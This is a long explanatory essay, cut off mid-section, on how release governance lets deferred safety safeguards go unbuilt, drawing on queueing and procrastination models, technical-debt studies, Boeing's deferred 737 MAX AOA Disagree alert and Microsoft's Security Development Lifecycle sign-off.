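# How release governance keeps deferred safety safeguards from being dropped

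## Why a postponed safeguard tends to stay postponed

Release governance is the rules for who may ship a software or AI system, what evidence they need, and what work can be left unfinished. Any organisation that ships software has such rules, even if the only one is that the lead engineer must agree. Many of these rules concern safeguards, which are features, controls or procedures meant to prevent or limit harm from a system. Teams facing a launch date often postpone a safeguard, usually in good faith, and many never build it.

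Suppose a team of six that makes customer-service software is building an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. The agent answers customers' emails. Sending an email is an external action, meaning one that changes something outside the agent's own workspace, as paying an invoice or deleting live data would. At the design stage, the whole team agreed that the agent needs an approval gate, a step that holds an automated system's action until a person or a separate check allows it. The gate would be a screen on which an employee reads each draft before it is sent. Ten days before the launch, the screen still loses drafts when two employees open the same one, and the sales department has already given customers the date. The product manager suggests launching without the gate and finishing it "in the next sprint" (a sprint is a fixed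 period of work, often two weeks, that a software team plans as a unit). Nobody objects, and the agent ships on time.

The gate is now a deferred safeguard, meaning that its makers agreed it was needed, or had promised it, but left it out of a release to add later. If the team had instead rejected the gate because its agent sends only delivery receipts, a colleague who disagreed could have disputed that reasoning. A deferral leaves no such reasoning to dispute, since everybody already agrees that the gate should exist. If enough sprints go by, the deferral can also become a rejection in effect, without anyone having decided to reject the gate.

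A company with more developed release governance would have made this harder, or at least more visible. It might have a release gate, a condition that a system must meet before it ships. Unlike an approval gate, which holds up one action, a release gate holds up the whole product. The company might also require sign-off, a named person's or body's recorded approval of the release. To launch without meeting a requirement, the team would then need a recorded permission called an exception, which many companies call a waiver or a risk acceptance. A well-drafted exception has an expiry date, by which the team must have the safeguard in place or ask again. It may also require the team to run an interim control, a temporary measure that reduces the risk until the deferred safeguard is ready, such as a cap of twenty emails a day. Some AI developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which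 safeguards they will have in place at each level of model capability. The invented team has only a ticket in its backlog, the list of work that a team has accepted but not scheduled.

### The ticket in the queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of how long the ticket will wait. Suppose the team handles one task at a time, finishes whatever it starts, and picks up a low-priority task only when no urgent one is waiting. Urgent tasks include outages, customers' bug reports, and features the sales department has promised. Virtamo derives the average wait under these rules in *Priority queues*, a set of university lecture notes.

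Write r1 for the share of the team's capacity that urgent work takes, r2 for the share that low-priority work takes, and W0 for the average time a newly arrived task waits for the task already in progress. An urgent newcomer waits for that task and for the urgent ones ahead of it, which comes to W1 = W0/(1 − r1). A low-priority newcomer waits for the task in progress, for every task of either kind already in line, and then for all the urgent work that arrives while it stands there. The last part feeds on itself, because a longer wait lets more urgent tasks arrive and step in front. In symbols, W2 = W0 + r1·W1 + r2·W2 + r1·W2, and solving for W2 gives

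W2 = W0 / ((1 − r1)(1 − r1 − r2)).

If tasks arrive at random, and their lengths average one week and follow an exponential distribution (many short tasks, a few long ones), W0 is simply r1 + r2 weeks. The formula then yields these average waits:

| Urgent share | Low-priority share | Wait for urgent work | Wait for low-priority work | Wait for all work, in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
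| 0.80 | 0.10 | 4.5 weeks | 45 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 6.3 weeks | 127 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 9.8 weeks | 490 weeks | 49 weeks |

The team in the first row has a tenth of its time free, but its approval gate still waits most of a year. Five more percentage points of urgent work nearly triple the wait. With a wait of 490 weeks, more than nine years, the company will probably withdraw the product before the team reaches the safeguard. If urgent work fills all the team's capacity, the low-priority queue grows without limit and the team never reaches the safeguard.

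These are long-run averages for a team that always follows its priority order. Real teams have several people working in parallel, and a manager can move a ticket forward at any time, so 45 weeks is not a forecast. On real teams, the wait still depends far more on how little slack the team has than on how large the safeguard is, because a one-day fix and a one-month fix wait in the same queue.

Virtamo also sets out a conservation theorem, proved by the queueing theorist Leonard Kleinrock, that changing the order of service cannot change the total wait across all classes when each class's wait is weighted by its share of the load. The last column of the table illustrates this. If the first team took tasks in order of arrival, every task would wait nine weeks. The urgent-first rule halves that wait for urgent work and multiplies it by five for the rest.

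Operating system designers faced the same problem with programs that never got their turn on the processor. Their standard remedy is "aging", in which the scheduler raises a task's priority the longer it waits, so that even the lowest-priority task eventually outranks a new urgent one. A software team could do this by moving every safeguard ticket up one priority class each month. An expiry date is a cruder form of aging, in which the ticket's priority stays flat for months and then jumps to the top. Kleinrock's theorem implies that aging makes some customer's bug wait longer, and somebody with enough authority has to accept that delay. A feature freeze, when the team stops adding features to finish safety, security or reliability work, reduces the other term in the formula, the urgent share. If the freeze cuts that share from 0.80 to 0.50, the average wait for low-priority work falls from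 45 weeks to three.

### Putting it off with time to spare

People put off even work that they have time for, so a crowded queue cannot be the whole explanation. Akerlof (1991) argued in *Procrastination and Obedience* that a series of decisions, each causing a small loss, can together cause a large one. In his example, which Kleinberg and Oren (2014) retell in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, he had to send a package, and each day of delay meant a small loss. Posting it was a nuisance, and each morning something else looked more pressing, so he resolved to send it the next day. He did this for months, until a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.

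The explanation is present bias, the tendency to give immediate burdens and benefits extra weight over all later ones. Building the approval gate places a burden c on the team in the sprint when it does the work, and each sprint of delay adds a burden d in complaints, corrections and risk. The team counts any future burden at only a fraction b of its full size. Building now therefore feels like c, while building next sprint feels like b(c + d). Whenever b(c + d) is less than c, the team prefers to wait, and it faces the same comparison next sprint.

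Suppose the effort of building the gate, c, is 10 and the weight the team gives to future burdens, b, is 0.7. The team then delays forever if the loss from each sprint of delay, d, is below about 4.3. With d at 2, the team weighs building now at 10 and building next sprint at 8.4, so it postpones the gate. A team without the bias would compare 10 with 12 and start today. After ten sprints, the biased team has lost 20 to delay, twice the effort of building the gate, and still has no gate. Each decision to postpone looked at most slightly foolish, which was Akerlof's point.

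Suppose the team will owe an extra penalty next sprint if the gate is still missing then. With d at 2, any penalty above about 2.3 is enough to make the team build the gate now, because waiting comes to 0.7 × (10 + 2 + 2.3), or just over the 10 for building it now. That penalty is less than a quarter of the 10 for the work itself, but its timing matters more than its size. If it isn't due for six months, the team can keep planning to build the gate next sprint and still expect to avoid the penalty, so the model predicts that the team will put off the work until the last sprint before the due date.

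Repeated postponement depends on the team believing its own promise. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares naive people, who expect to overcome their present bias tomorrow, with sophisticated people, who know they won't. In one example, a person must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in turn. Someone without the bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. A naive person with b at one half puts it off three times and misses the best. A sophisticated person with the same bias puts it off once, foresees that another delay would lead to more, and writes it on the second Saturday. With the approval gate's numbers, a team aware of its bias would accept a delay of one sprint (8.4) or two (9.8), but not three (11.2). How long the safeguard waits therefore depends largely on whether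 the team bases "next sprint" on its own record or only on hope.

Reminders help less than one might think. In *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination*, Ericson (2014) modelled people who may forget or postpone a task, and found that those with present bias also put off setting up reminders. A backlog ticket is a weak reminder because someone has to go and look at it.

These models describe one person, but there is some reason to think that organisations also behave as if b were low. The manager who launches on time gets the credit this quarter, while the problems caused by a missing gate may fall on the support desk, customers or the manager's successor. The gate can therefore slip even if none of these people is a procrastinator.

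### How repairs crowd out prevention

The queue model takes the amount of urgent work as given, but a missing safeguard can add to it. For example, if an agent without an approval gate sends a wrong price to forty customers, the people who would have built the gate spend the week apologising. *Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) analyses where such a loop leads. It draws on more than five years of research on product development at large American manufacturers. The researchers conducted four case studies (in cars, telecommunications, semiconductors and recreational products), then studied one of the four firms more closely, following three successive model years and spending over fifteen months on site.

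They kept finding firefighting, the unplanned use of developers to fix problems discovered late. In their simplest model, a company launches one product a year. It is always finishing this year's product while doing the early work on next year's, such as writing down what customers need and checking that the technology works. When the company is short of people, it assigns them to the product nearest launch. The next product then gets less early work and reaches the design stage with more faults, so a year later it takes even more people away from the product after it.

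The model has a tipping point. A company that completes 60 per cent of its planned early work this year will complete about 75 per cent next year and nearly all of it the year after. One that completes 40 per cent will complete about 25 per cent next year, and eventually none. Two firms with the same people and products can end up in opposite states because one had a bad year. In a further simulation, Repenning and colleagues gave a healthy company a single year of extra work. It recovered from a 20 per cent overload but never from a 25 per cent one, even though the workload had gone back to normal. A company that is busier to begin with can be tipped by a smaller overload.

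The percentages come from a stylised simulation of manufacturers, and there is no reason to expect a software team to reach its tipping point at the same values. The mechanism is easier to believe, partly because the field studies suggest why managers fail to notice it. Moving people to a project in crisis helps quickly and visibly, while the damage appears years later and is hard to trace to anyone's decision. Repenning and colleagues found that managers then tend to blame their developers, whom they can see skipping the early steps. Firms also rewarded the rescuers. One senior manager said his company made heroes of engineers who forced a late change through, while nobody got noticed for doing the routine testing months ahead.

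Because of this loop, they recommend keeping some people unassigned, cancelling weak projects before the design stage, and redrawing the whole plan when one project runs into trouble, instead of hoping to catch up. They also warn against two popular remedies. Fixing only the important problems leaves dissatisfied customers, who add to the pressure on the next product. Postponing a troubled project without removing any work moves the overload into the following year, which is roughly what the invented team did with its gate.

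### What becomes of shortcuts and known flaws

Nobody seems to have counted deferred safeguards. The nearest thing researchers have measured on a large scale is self-admitted technical debt, meaning shortcuts that programmers acknowledged in code comments, typically beginning with "TODO" or "HACK". Most of these shortcuts concern tidiness or missing features and would hurt nobody. But they resemble deferred safeguards in one essential way, which is that the person who left the work undone agreed that it needed doing.

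The share of these shortcuts that developers later remove varies widely between studies. Potdar and Shihab began this line of research in 2014 with four large open-source projects and found that between 26.3 and 63.5 per cent were removed, according to *FIXME* (2022), a study of shortcuts in database code. Bavota and Russo put the share at about 57 per cent in 2016. In 2017, Maldonado and colleagues found an average of 74.4 per cent across five projects, with average lifetimes from 82 to 613 days. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) cites both results in its review of earlier work.

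*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) covers newer code. The researchers traced comments that admit shortcuts through the histories of 159 projects built around large language models, 159 that use older machine learning and 159 with no machine learning. Developers had removed 49.1 per cent of the shortcuts in the language-model projects, where the median shortcut survived 553 days, against 401 in older machine learning and 776 in ordinary software. But they had removed the first shortcut in a file in only 4.2 per cent of files. Selvanayagam and colleagues think that later code gets built on top of the early compromise until it is too hard to change. If so, a gate that a team leaves out of the first version will be harder to add later than at the start, and c in the procrastination model grows while the team waits. The true survival times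 may well be shorter, though, because when the researchers checked 377 of the comments their software had found by hand, 44 per cent did not admit a shortcut, and developers have no reason to delete such comments.

Evidence from open-source projects may also overstate how long companies leave problems unfixed. *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items* (Zabardast, Bennin and Gonzalez Huerta, 2020) compared 31 open-source systems with only two industrial ones, and found that the industrial developers cleared faults in their code faster. But *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020), which followed three Java applications through their whole history, found that developers did not appear to deal with the severe problems first. We therefore cannot assume that a safeguard will move up the backlog just because it is important.

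The evidence for blaming deadlines is weaker than is commonly believed. Potdar and Shihab found no correlation between time pressure and the number of shortcuts that developers admitted to, and more experienced developers introduced most of them. The language-model projects, developed during a commercial race, had about the same density of admitted shortcuts as older machine-learning projects (3.95 against 4.10 per cent of comments). However, Repenning and colleagues found that overload damaged quality, both in their simulations and in the factories they visited. Perhaps pressure matters less when developers take a shortcut, which they do anyway, than in the months afterwards, when it determines whether anyone has time to go back and fix it.

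Code written by AI assistants offers some support for that reading. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,600 changes made by five assistants in 6,299 public projects, ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each change, and then looked for the same faults in the latest version. Overall, 22.7 per cent of the faults remained, including 21.3 per cent of those less than three months old and 22.8 per cent of those more than nine months old. If developers worked steadily through old faults, a much smaller share of the older group should have remained. Developers seem instead to fix a fault soon or leave it, although the age groups also differ in other ways and the figures for the middle groups do not follow a clear pattern. The assistants also introduced about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. Nobody had knowingly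 deferred these faults, most were trivial, and the assistants were older than today's, so the study is evidence about how long neglected problems last, not about whether people keep promises to fix them.

The largest figures on security flaws in companies come from Veracode, a vendor that sells the scanning tools that find them. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of organisations had flaws that had stayed open for more than a year, up from 74 per cent in 2025. The share with such long-standing flaws that were both severe and likely to attract an attacker rose from 50 to 60 per cent. Half of flaws were fixed within 243 days, down from 252 the year before. Five years before that, the figure had been 171 days, as Security MEA's *Half Of Organizations Struggle With Critical Security Debt* reported from the company's 2025 edition. Cyentia's *2026 State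 of Software Security* (2026), a summary by Veracode's research partner, reports that the data cover 1.6 million applications and that detection improves a little each year while the capacity to fix flaws hardly changes.

Veracode has an interest in alarming numbers, and a large company counts towards the 82 per cent if it has a single year-old flaw. The half-life is more informative, and it is consistent with a queue in which companies find flaws faster than they fix them, so the old ones stay. Help Net Security's *Security debt is becoming a governance issue for CISOs* describes the year-old flaws as items that have already been through several planning cycles and were repeatedly deferred when the roadmap changed or a release freeze came. Somebody at these companies probably looked at the flaw each time and moved it to the next cycle.

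### When waiting is the better choice

Deferring a safeguard can still be the right choice. The hypothetical team does not yet know which emails are dangerous. If it builds the gate before launch, the gate will probably hold every message, and employees who approve three hundred harmless drafts a day will soon approve the harmful one without reading it. A month of use with a few friendly customers might show that only refunds and legal complaints need human review, and the resulting gate would take less effort and work better. In the terms of the procrastination model, if waiting one sprint cuts the effort of building from 10 units to 7 and the delay does 2 units of harm, even a team with no bias should wait, because waiting brings the total to 9 instead of 10.

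Some work cannot start yet. In the hand-checked sample of Selvanayagam and colleagues, 11.2 per cent of the classified shortcuts were waiting for somebody else to update a library or framework. Holding back a release also leaves customers without a useful product and disrupts other teams that planned around the date, which was why the managers in one project that Repenning and colleagues followed felt unable to postpone it.

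People who know they procrastinate can overcorrect, too. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe someone who would write a better paper on Saturday but writes a worse one on Friday night for fear of putting it off until Sunday. A rule that no agent ships without its full set of safeguards might likewise produce rushed safeguards that satisfy the rule but stop very little.

Teams usually compromise by launching with an interim control, but the procrastination model implies that this can lead them to keep postponing the full safeguard. Suppose the team's loss from sending emails without a gate is 5 per sprint. That is above the threshold of 4.3, so the team builds the gate at once. Capping the agent at twenty emails a day makes customers safer this week, but it also reduces the loss to 2, which is below the threshold, so the team puts off the gate. The cap is still worth having, but it needs a near deadline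 and a consequence for missing it that outweighs the team's preference for waiting, which is about 2.3.

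## Boeing's cockpit alert left for a later software update

In August 2017, Boeing discovered that a warning it had promised on every 737 MAX, its new airliner, did not work on most of them. It decided to fix the warning in a software update due in 2020. The original fault was a mistake, but this decision made the warning a deferred safeguard. Unlike the invented team's approval gate, it had a written review and a date. But Boeing told neither the airlines nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

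On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both accidents, a faulty sensor fed wrong data to MCAS, a new automatic system that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The broken warning was meant to alert pilots to this kind of sensor fault.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The chapter on the alert draws mostly on Boeing's written account, a letter from the supplier's lawyer and dated internal documents, so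 its chronology is more reliable than its comments on Boeing's motives.

### An alert tied to an optional dial

An aircraft's angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle grows too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The 737 measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose. Vanes sometimes fail, so an alert called AOA Disagree appears on the pilots' display when the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert does not show which vane is wrong. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Boeing made the alert standard on the previous generation of 737s in 2006, after a customer asked for it, and told airlines that it was standard on the MAX too.

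Boeing also sold an optional angle of attack indicator, a dial that shows the reading itself. Fewer than 20 per cent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had one.

The company now called Collins Aerospace wrote the display software. In January 2014, a joint review with Boeing produced a requirement that tied the alert to the optional dial. Collins questioned the link in June, and in November a second joint review concluded that the alert should work independently of the dial. The versions that Collins delivered in January and April 2015 met that requirement. In May, Boeing reported that the alert could appear together with a flag meaning that one side had no valid reading, in which case comparing the two sides was pointless. On 14 July, Collins fixed this by making the software check that the dial was on display before showing the alert. On an aircraft without the dial,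 that check always failed, so the alert never appeared. Boeing retested the software, confirmed that the flag problem was fixed, and closed the report on 29 July, apparently without anyone there noticing that the alert now depended on the dial.

In a statement of 5 May 2019 (reproduced in ASDNews, 2019), Boeing attributed the link to "the software delivered to Boeing". That is accurate, but it omits that Boeing itself tested and accepted the change.

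### The decision to wait until 2020

The FAA certified the first MAX model in March 2017, and airlines began flying it in May. Boeing's tests exposed the fault that August, and the company told Collins in a problem report dated 10 August that the alert should not depend on the dial. Systems engineers, pilots and specialists in crew operations then reviewed whether the fault made the aircraft unsafe and whether the repair could wait. They concluded that the missing alert did not reduce safety, so Boeing could leave the repair for the next planned display update, which it expected to release in 2020, when the MAX 10, the largest model, was due to enter service. An "authorized representative", a Boeing employee who carries out certification work on the FAA's behalf, agreed. Boeing recorded the deferral in a certification document on 8 September and confirmed it to Collins on 7 November.

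Boeing said in the *Press Statement* printed by Runway Girl Network that the alert and the dial "provide supplemental information only". Pilots' checklists and training relied on other indications, such as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when a stall is near. Boeing also told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the alert was never meant to prompt any particular action. A crew without it would still see warnings about airspeed and altitude. If that is right, it was sensible to fix a small defect in an update that Boeing was going to certify anyway.

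However, Boeing acknowledged to the committee that the alert would help a crew understand the effects of an undetected sensor failure. On the MAX, such a failure could trigger MCAS, which relied on a single vane and which Boeing had not described to most pilots. Boeing later changed MCAS to use the comparison between the two vanes, which in 2017 had served only to inform the crew. MCAS now does not activate if the vanes differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted.

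Boeing planned to tell airlines about the faulty alert. Its problem report mentioned doing so through a Fleet Team Digest, a notice about issues with aircraft in service. On 5 October 2017, an employee argued for a stronger notice, a bulletin telling pilots "what they may be missing". A colleague preferred the digest because Boeing did not regard the fault as a safety issue and crews had no procedure to follow. Boeing drafted the digest but never sent it. On 16 August 2018, a year after discovering the fault, it issued a manual for Lion Air that still described a working alert. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told Congress in October 2019, "I am not sure why we didn't notify the customers of that." According to Boeing, its senior leaders learned of the fault only after the Lion Air crash.

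By November 2018, Boeing had delivered about 250 MAX aircraft. More than 80 per cent lacked the dial, so the alert did not work on roughly 200. Boeing is described in the committee's timeline as having delivered all 200 "knowingly", which is slightly overstated because some had left the factory before August 2017. The fleet was therefore still small when the reviewers agreed to tolerate the problem, and every later delivery without the dial made the problem larger.

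### A repair in fifteen weeks

Boeing told the FAA about the fault only after the Lion Air crash, though accounts differ on when. The House committee puts the briefing before 6 November 2018, when Boeing sent pilots a bulletin about false angle of attack readings. AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) puts it after the FAA's directive of 7 November. The headline of Engineering News' *Boeing did not disclose 737 MAX alert issue to FAA* puts the delay at 13 months, but it was more than 14 months counting from the August 2017 problem report.

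Boeing then stopped waiting for 2020 and sent Collins revised requirements on 14 November 2018. The FAA certified the new software 103 days later, on 25 February 2019. If Boeing had started on the day it opened the problem report and worked at the same pace, the software would have been ready in November 2017. Even at a third of that pace, it would have been ready in June 2018, four months before the crash. However, a company under investigation can work faster than usual, and airlines would still have needed time to install the update. Boeing had delivered only one aircraft with the new software when the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019.

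A Boeing safety review board concluded on 6 December 2018 that the missing alert "was not a safety issue", and an FAA board also found no unsafe condition in February 2019. Boeing had therefore moved the repair forward by a year or more even though it still considered the repair unnecessary for safety.

### What the alert might have changed

On 28 October 2018, the day before the crash, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the Lion Air aircraft's left vane with a refurbished one that read 21 degrees wrong, more than twice the difference needed to trigger the alert. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker ran throughout and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the motor MCAS was using, and they landed safely. The captain reported a problem but did not mention the stick shaker or the switches that had stopped MCAS, and the aircraft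 next left Jakarta as flight 610.

A working alert could have pointed that first crew, and then the mechanics in Jakarta, towards the vanes. The committee counts this as one of at least three missed chances to catch the faulty part, along with the repair shop's test and the installation check in Denpasar. It quotes Indonesia's accident investigators, who found that the missing alert helped leave crews without valid information and significantly reduced their awareness of what was happening. The investigators also objected that crews did not know the alert could not appear.

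These findings concern what the crews could know, not whether a working alert would have saved flight 610, whose pilots would have had one more message among many. The committee said only that the alert "could have" led someone to the sensor, and it conceded that Boeing's actions may not have directly jeopardised any aircraft. Ethiopian Airlines had not bought the dial either, so the alert did not work on its aircraft.

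### Why the date was not enough

The date that Boeing set in 2017 for the update depended on the launch of another product, the MAX 10. That aircraft did not enter service in 2020, and the FAA did not certify it until October 2026, a delay caused largely by the crashes and the reforms that followed. Nobody can know when the update would have arrived without them. But tying a repair to a launch means that a delay to the launch can also delay the repair, and Boeing's plan did not require the company to seek permission again if that happened.

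An independent reviewer who considered only whether the aircraft was safe without the alert might not have helped, because the FAA's own board agreed with Boeing that it was. A reviewer who compared the aircraft with its approved design would have reached a different result. On 11 July 2019, Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, wrote to the committee that safety rules had not required the alert. Once the alert was part of the approved design, however, it had to work on every MAX Boeing produced. By that standard, Boeing needed to repair the alert or obtain an exception before delivering more aircraft. FAA staff could not consider an exception for a fault they did not know about.

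Boeing could also have committed to reopening the decision after delivering a set number of aircraft. If the deferral had covered only the next thirty deliveries, for instance, Boeing would have had to reconsider it while the affected fleet was still small. A scheduled repeat of the safety review would probably have changed little, since even the board that met after the Lion Air crash reached the same conclusion as before.

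Of the missing safeguards, a notice to people outside Boeing would probably have been the most useful, and Boeing had already drafted one. An airline that knew of the fault could have bought the dial, which made the alert work. As an interim control, it could also have warned its pilots that a missing message did not mean the vanes agreed. Airlines that believed the alert was standard would presumably have asked when they would get it, which would have made delay more uncomfortable for Boeing. The FAA would also have learned that the aircraft did not match the approved design.

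Notice alone would not have been enough, though. The November 2018 bulletin listed the alert as a sign of bad data only on aircraft with the dial, and the alert still did not work on the Ethiopian aircraft four months later. Breaking the rule also appeared to have no consequence. When the committee published its report in September 2020, it knew of no FAA action to hold Boeing accountable for the alert.

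### The 2022 law and its clock

Congress was more demanding about a later deferral on the same aircraft. In December 2020, it responded to the crashes by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Beginning on 27 December 2022, the act barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner design unless its cockpit had a more modern alerting system. Such a system must distinguish warnings, cautions and advisories, and help pilots decide which problem to deal with first. When the ban took effect, the FAA had not yet certified the MAX 10 or the smallest model, the MAX 7.

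Two days later, Congress exempted any design whose maker had applied for certification before 27 December 2020, including both models. In return, it required other improvements on every MAX, including those already flying. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* defines these "safety enhancements" as an enhanced angle of attack system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed alerts, or equivalent changes the FAA approves.

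Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each vane behaves as it should at a given moment. As the nose lifts at take-off, for example, the vane should briefly read high, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gathered speed. If it doesn't, the software blocks the faulty reading or substitutes a default value, and an "AOA FAIL" message shows the pilots which side has failed. The old alert showed only that the two sides differed. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every vane failure in them, though this is the manufacturer's assessment of its own design. Pilots also get a switch to silence a false stick shaker, a feature Canada's regulator had demanded when the MAX returned to service.

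The law's deadlines run from the day the FAA certifies the MAX 10. Each new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before it can fly, and one year after that day the FAA may no longer issue one to any MAX whose design lacks the enhancements. Three years after that day, nobody may operate a MAX without them. Boeing must pay for the changes, and the FAA must brief Congress every quarter on progress.

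In *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the FAA committed to checking that Boeing gives airlines the necessary instructions in time and to monitoring whether airlines retrofit their US-registered aircraft before the deadline. Airlines could not finish the retrofit early, because the FAA told them in *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* to expect the hardware installation instructions only after the MAX 10's certification.

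The FAA announced the MAX 7's certification on 3 August 2026, after requiring changes to the aircraft, including to its alerting system (FAA, 2026). It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, and the deadlines for the enhancements run from that date. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that new aircraft must have them from October 2027 and existing ones from October 2029. According to *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* (Werner, 2026), the first MAX 10 is due to go to the Canadian airline WestJet in 2027. Boeing said in June that after certification it would fit the system to all new MAX aircraft as standard and make a retrofit available for the rest. As of early December 2026, most of the existing fleet has yet to be retrofitted.

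Like Boeing's 2017 plan, the law ties the work to the MAX 10. As a result, no deadline was running for almost four years after Congress acted, and Boeing could keep delivering the models already in production without the enhancements. But Boeing had little reason to delay the MAX 10's certification, which would start the deadline. It had 1,555 orders for the MAX 10, more than 30 per cent of its outstanding MAX orders, and could deliver none of them before certification.

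In 2017, Boeing could keep delivering aircraft without repairing the alert, but if it misses the 2027 deadline, it cannot deliver new MAX aircraft until it complies. Airlines risk having aircraft grounded if they miss the 2029 deadline, so they have reason to press Boeing for parts and instructions. Congress could still move the dates, as it did with the earlier rule in 2022. If it doesn't, the last aircraft will get the new system by 20 October 2029, almost eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

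## Microsoft's security sign-off, and a known flaw left unfixed

Neither the airlines nor the FAA knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a broken alert. Microsoft tries to prevent its product teams from keeping a missing safeguard to themselves in this way. Since 2004, it has required a security specialist from outside the team to approve each product before it ships and to record what the team has left undone. But the requirement applies to releases, and one of the most damaging weaknesses in Microsoft's history was in a product that customers were already using.

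### A gate for every release

In a 2002 memo, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates told all employees that when choosing between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". Microsoft then halted development of its core software, including Windows, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*. Former employees told the news organisation ProPublica that the memo transformed the company at first. Product groups paid more attention to the staff who handled reports of security flaws, but those staff lost influence again over the years.

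A feature freeze is temporary, so Microsoft also needed a permanent rule. In 2004, it required its teams to follow the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security tasks that runs from a product's first plan to its release. Microsoft (2010) lists sixteen compulsory tasks in a guide for other companies. For example, developers must take a security class every year and work out at the design stage how an attacker might misuse the product. Microsoft described the guide as close but not identical to its own practice.

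Each project gets a security advisor from outside the team, who must be free to report that the team has broken the rules. At the start, the team and the advisor agree on a "bug bar", a limit on how severe a known flaw can be in a finished product. A typical bar rules out any known flaw rated "critical" or "important". They should never relax the bar once it is set. The team commits to the bar months before anybody has promised customers a launch date. The invented team with the email agent waited until ten days before its launch, when almost any safeguard looks optional, to decide which ones it could do without.

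The release gate is the Final Security Review. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a page of its detailed SDL instructions, advises teams to schedule the review four to six weeks before release, because it can take from a few days to six weeks. The advisor checks the analysis of possible attacks, the results of automated tests, and every security issue the team has deferred or rejected. A team that ships without sign-off, or falsely claims that the SDL does not apply to its product, fails immediately, and the matter goes to executives.

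The review has three possible outcomes:

- **Passed.** The team has fixed or mitigated every issue that the review identified.
- **Passed with exceptions.** The team has not met some requirements, but it has reached a compromise that the advisor accepts. The advisor lists the exceptions and certifies the rest.
- **Escalated.** The advisor and the team cannot agree, so the product cannot ship. The team must meet whatever requirements it can or ask senior management to decide. The two sides write a joint report on the risk and the business reason for accepting it. It usually goes to the head of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy.

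A team that wants an exception should ask well before the review, and the advisor may grant one only if the overall risk is tolerable. The team must log the exception and correct the problem in the next release. Microsoft gives the example of a weakness in an old design, which might have to wait because a team cannot remove it without rebuilding much of the product.

This is much stricter than putting a ticket in a backlog, because the next review also covers deferred issues and the advisor will see the exception again. But the deadline is the next release rather than a fixed date, and that release may be years away. The published instructions set no penalty for a team that reaches the next release with the same problem, nor do they bar the advisor from granting a second exception.

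Microsoft has since put a time limit on exceptions. Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* requires a manager senior enough for the risk to approve each exception, and to approve it again if the team needs longer. Managers also see the repair plan so that they can assign people to it. For online services, which Microsoft updates continually, a security manager and a privacy manager both check each requirement before release, according to Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment*. They also verify that the team has resolved any exceptions found in testing.

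It is hard to establish whether all this made the software safer. Microsoft credits the SDL with "fewer and less severe vulnerabilities" and lower development costs, but gives no counts from before and after 2004 to support the claim. Even those counts would be hard to interpret, because the number of known flaws in a product depends on how much code it contains and how many people are looking for flaws. Microsoft also introduced the training, tests and review together, so a fall in the count would not show what the review contributed. The count would also leave out any weakness that the company decided not to call a vulnerability.

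### Andrew Harris's warnings

ProPublica reported one such decision in June 2024. Andrew Harris joined Microsoft from the US Defense Department in 2014 and worked on a team that responded to break-ins at the company's most sensitive customers. In 2016, while investigating an attack on a large American technology company, he began to examine Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a Microsoft program that lets employees sign in once to reach nearly all their work software. He found that an intruder who had broken into an organisation's own servers could exploit AD FS to pose as a legitimate user of the organisation's cloud services and leave very little trace.

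Harris took the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, whose staff decide which reported flaws the company needs to address. They declined to act. They argued that an attacker would first have to break into a server on the customer's premises, and they considered that server the "security boundary" that mattered. The term had no formal definition at the time. Nate Warfield, who worked at the centre for four years from 2016, said it had become a joke among outside researchers, some of whom printed it on T-shirts.

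Harris then approached the team in charge of the product. He accepted that a permanent fix would take time, and proposed that in the meantime Microsoft advise customers to turn off the feature that gave them access to everything with a single sign-in. He says everyone agreed that the weakness was a huge issue, but "everyone violently disagreed with me that we should move quickly to fix it".

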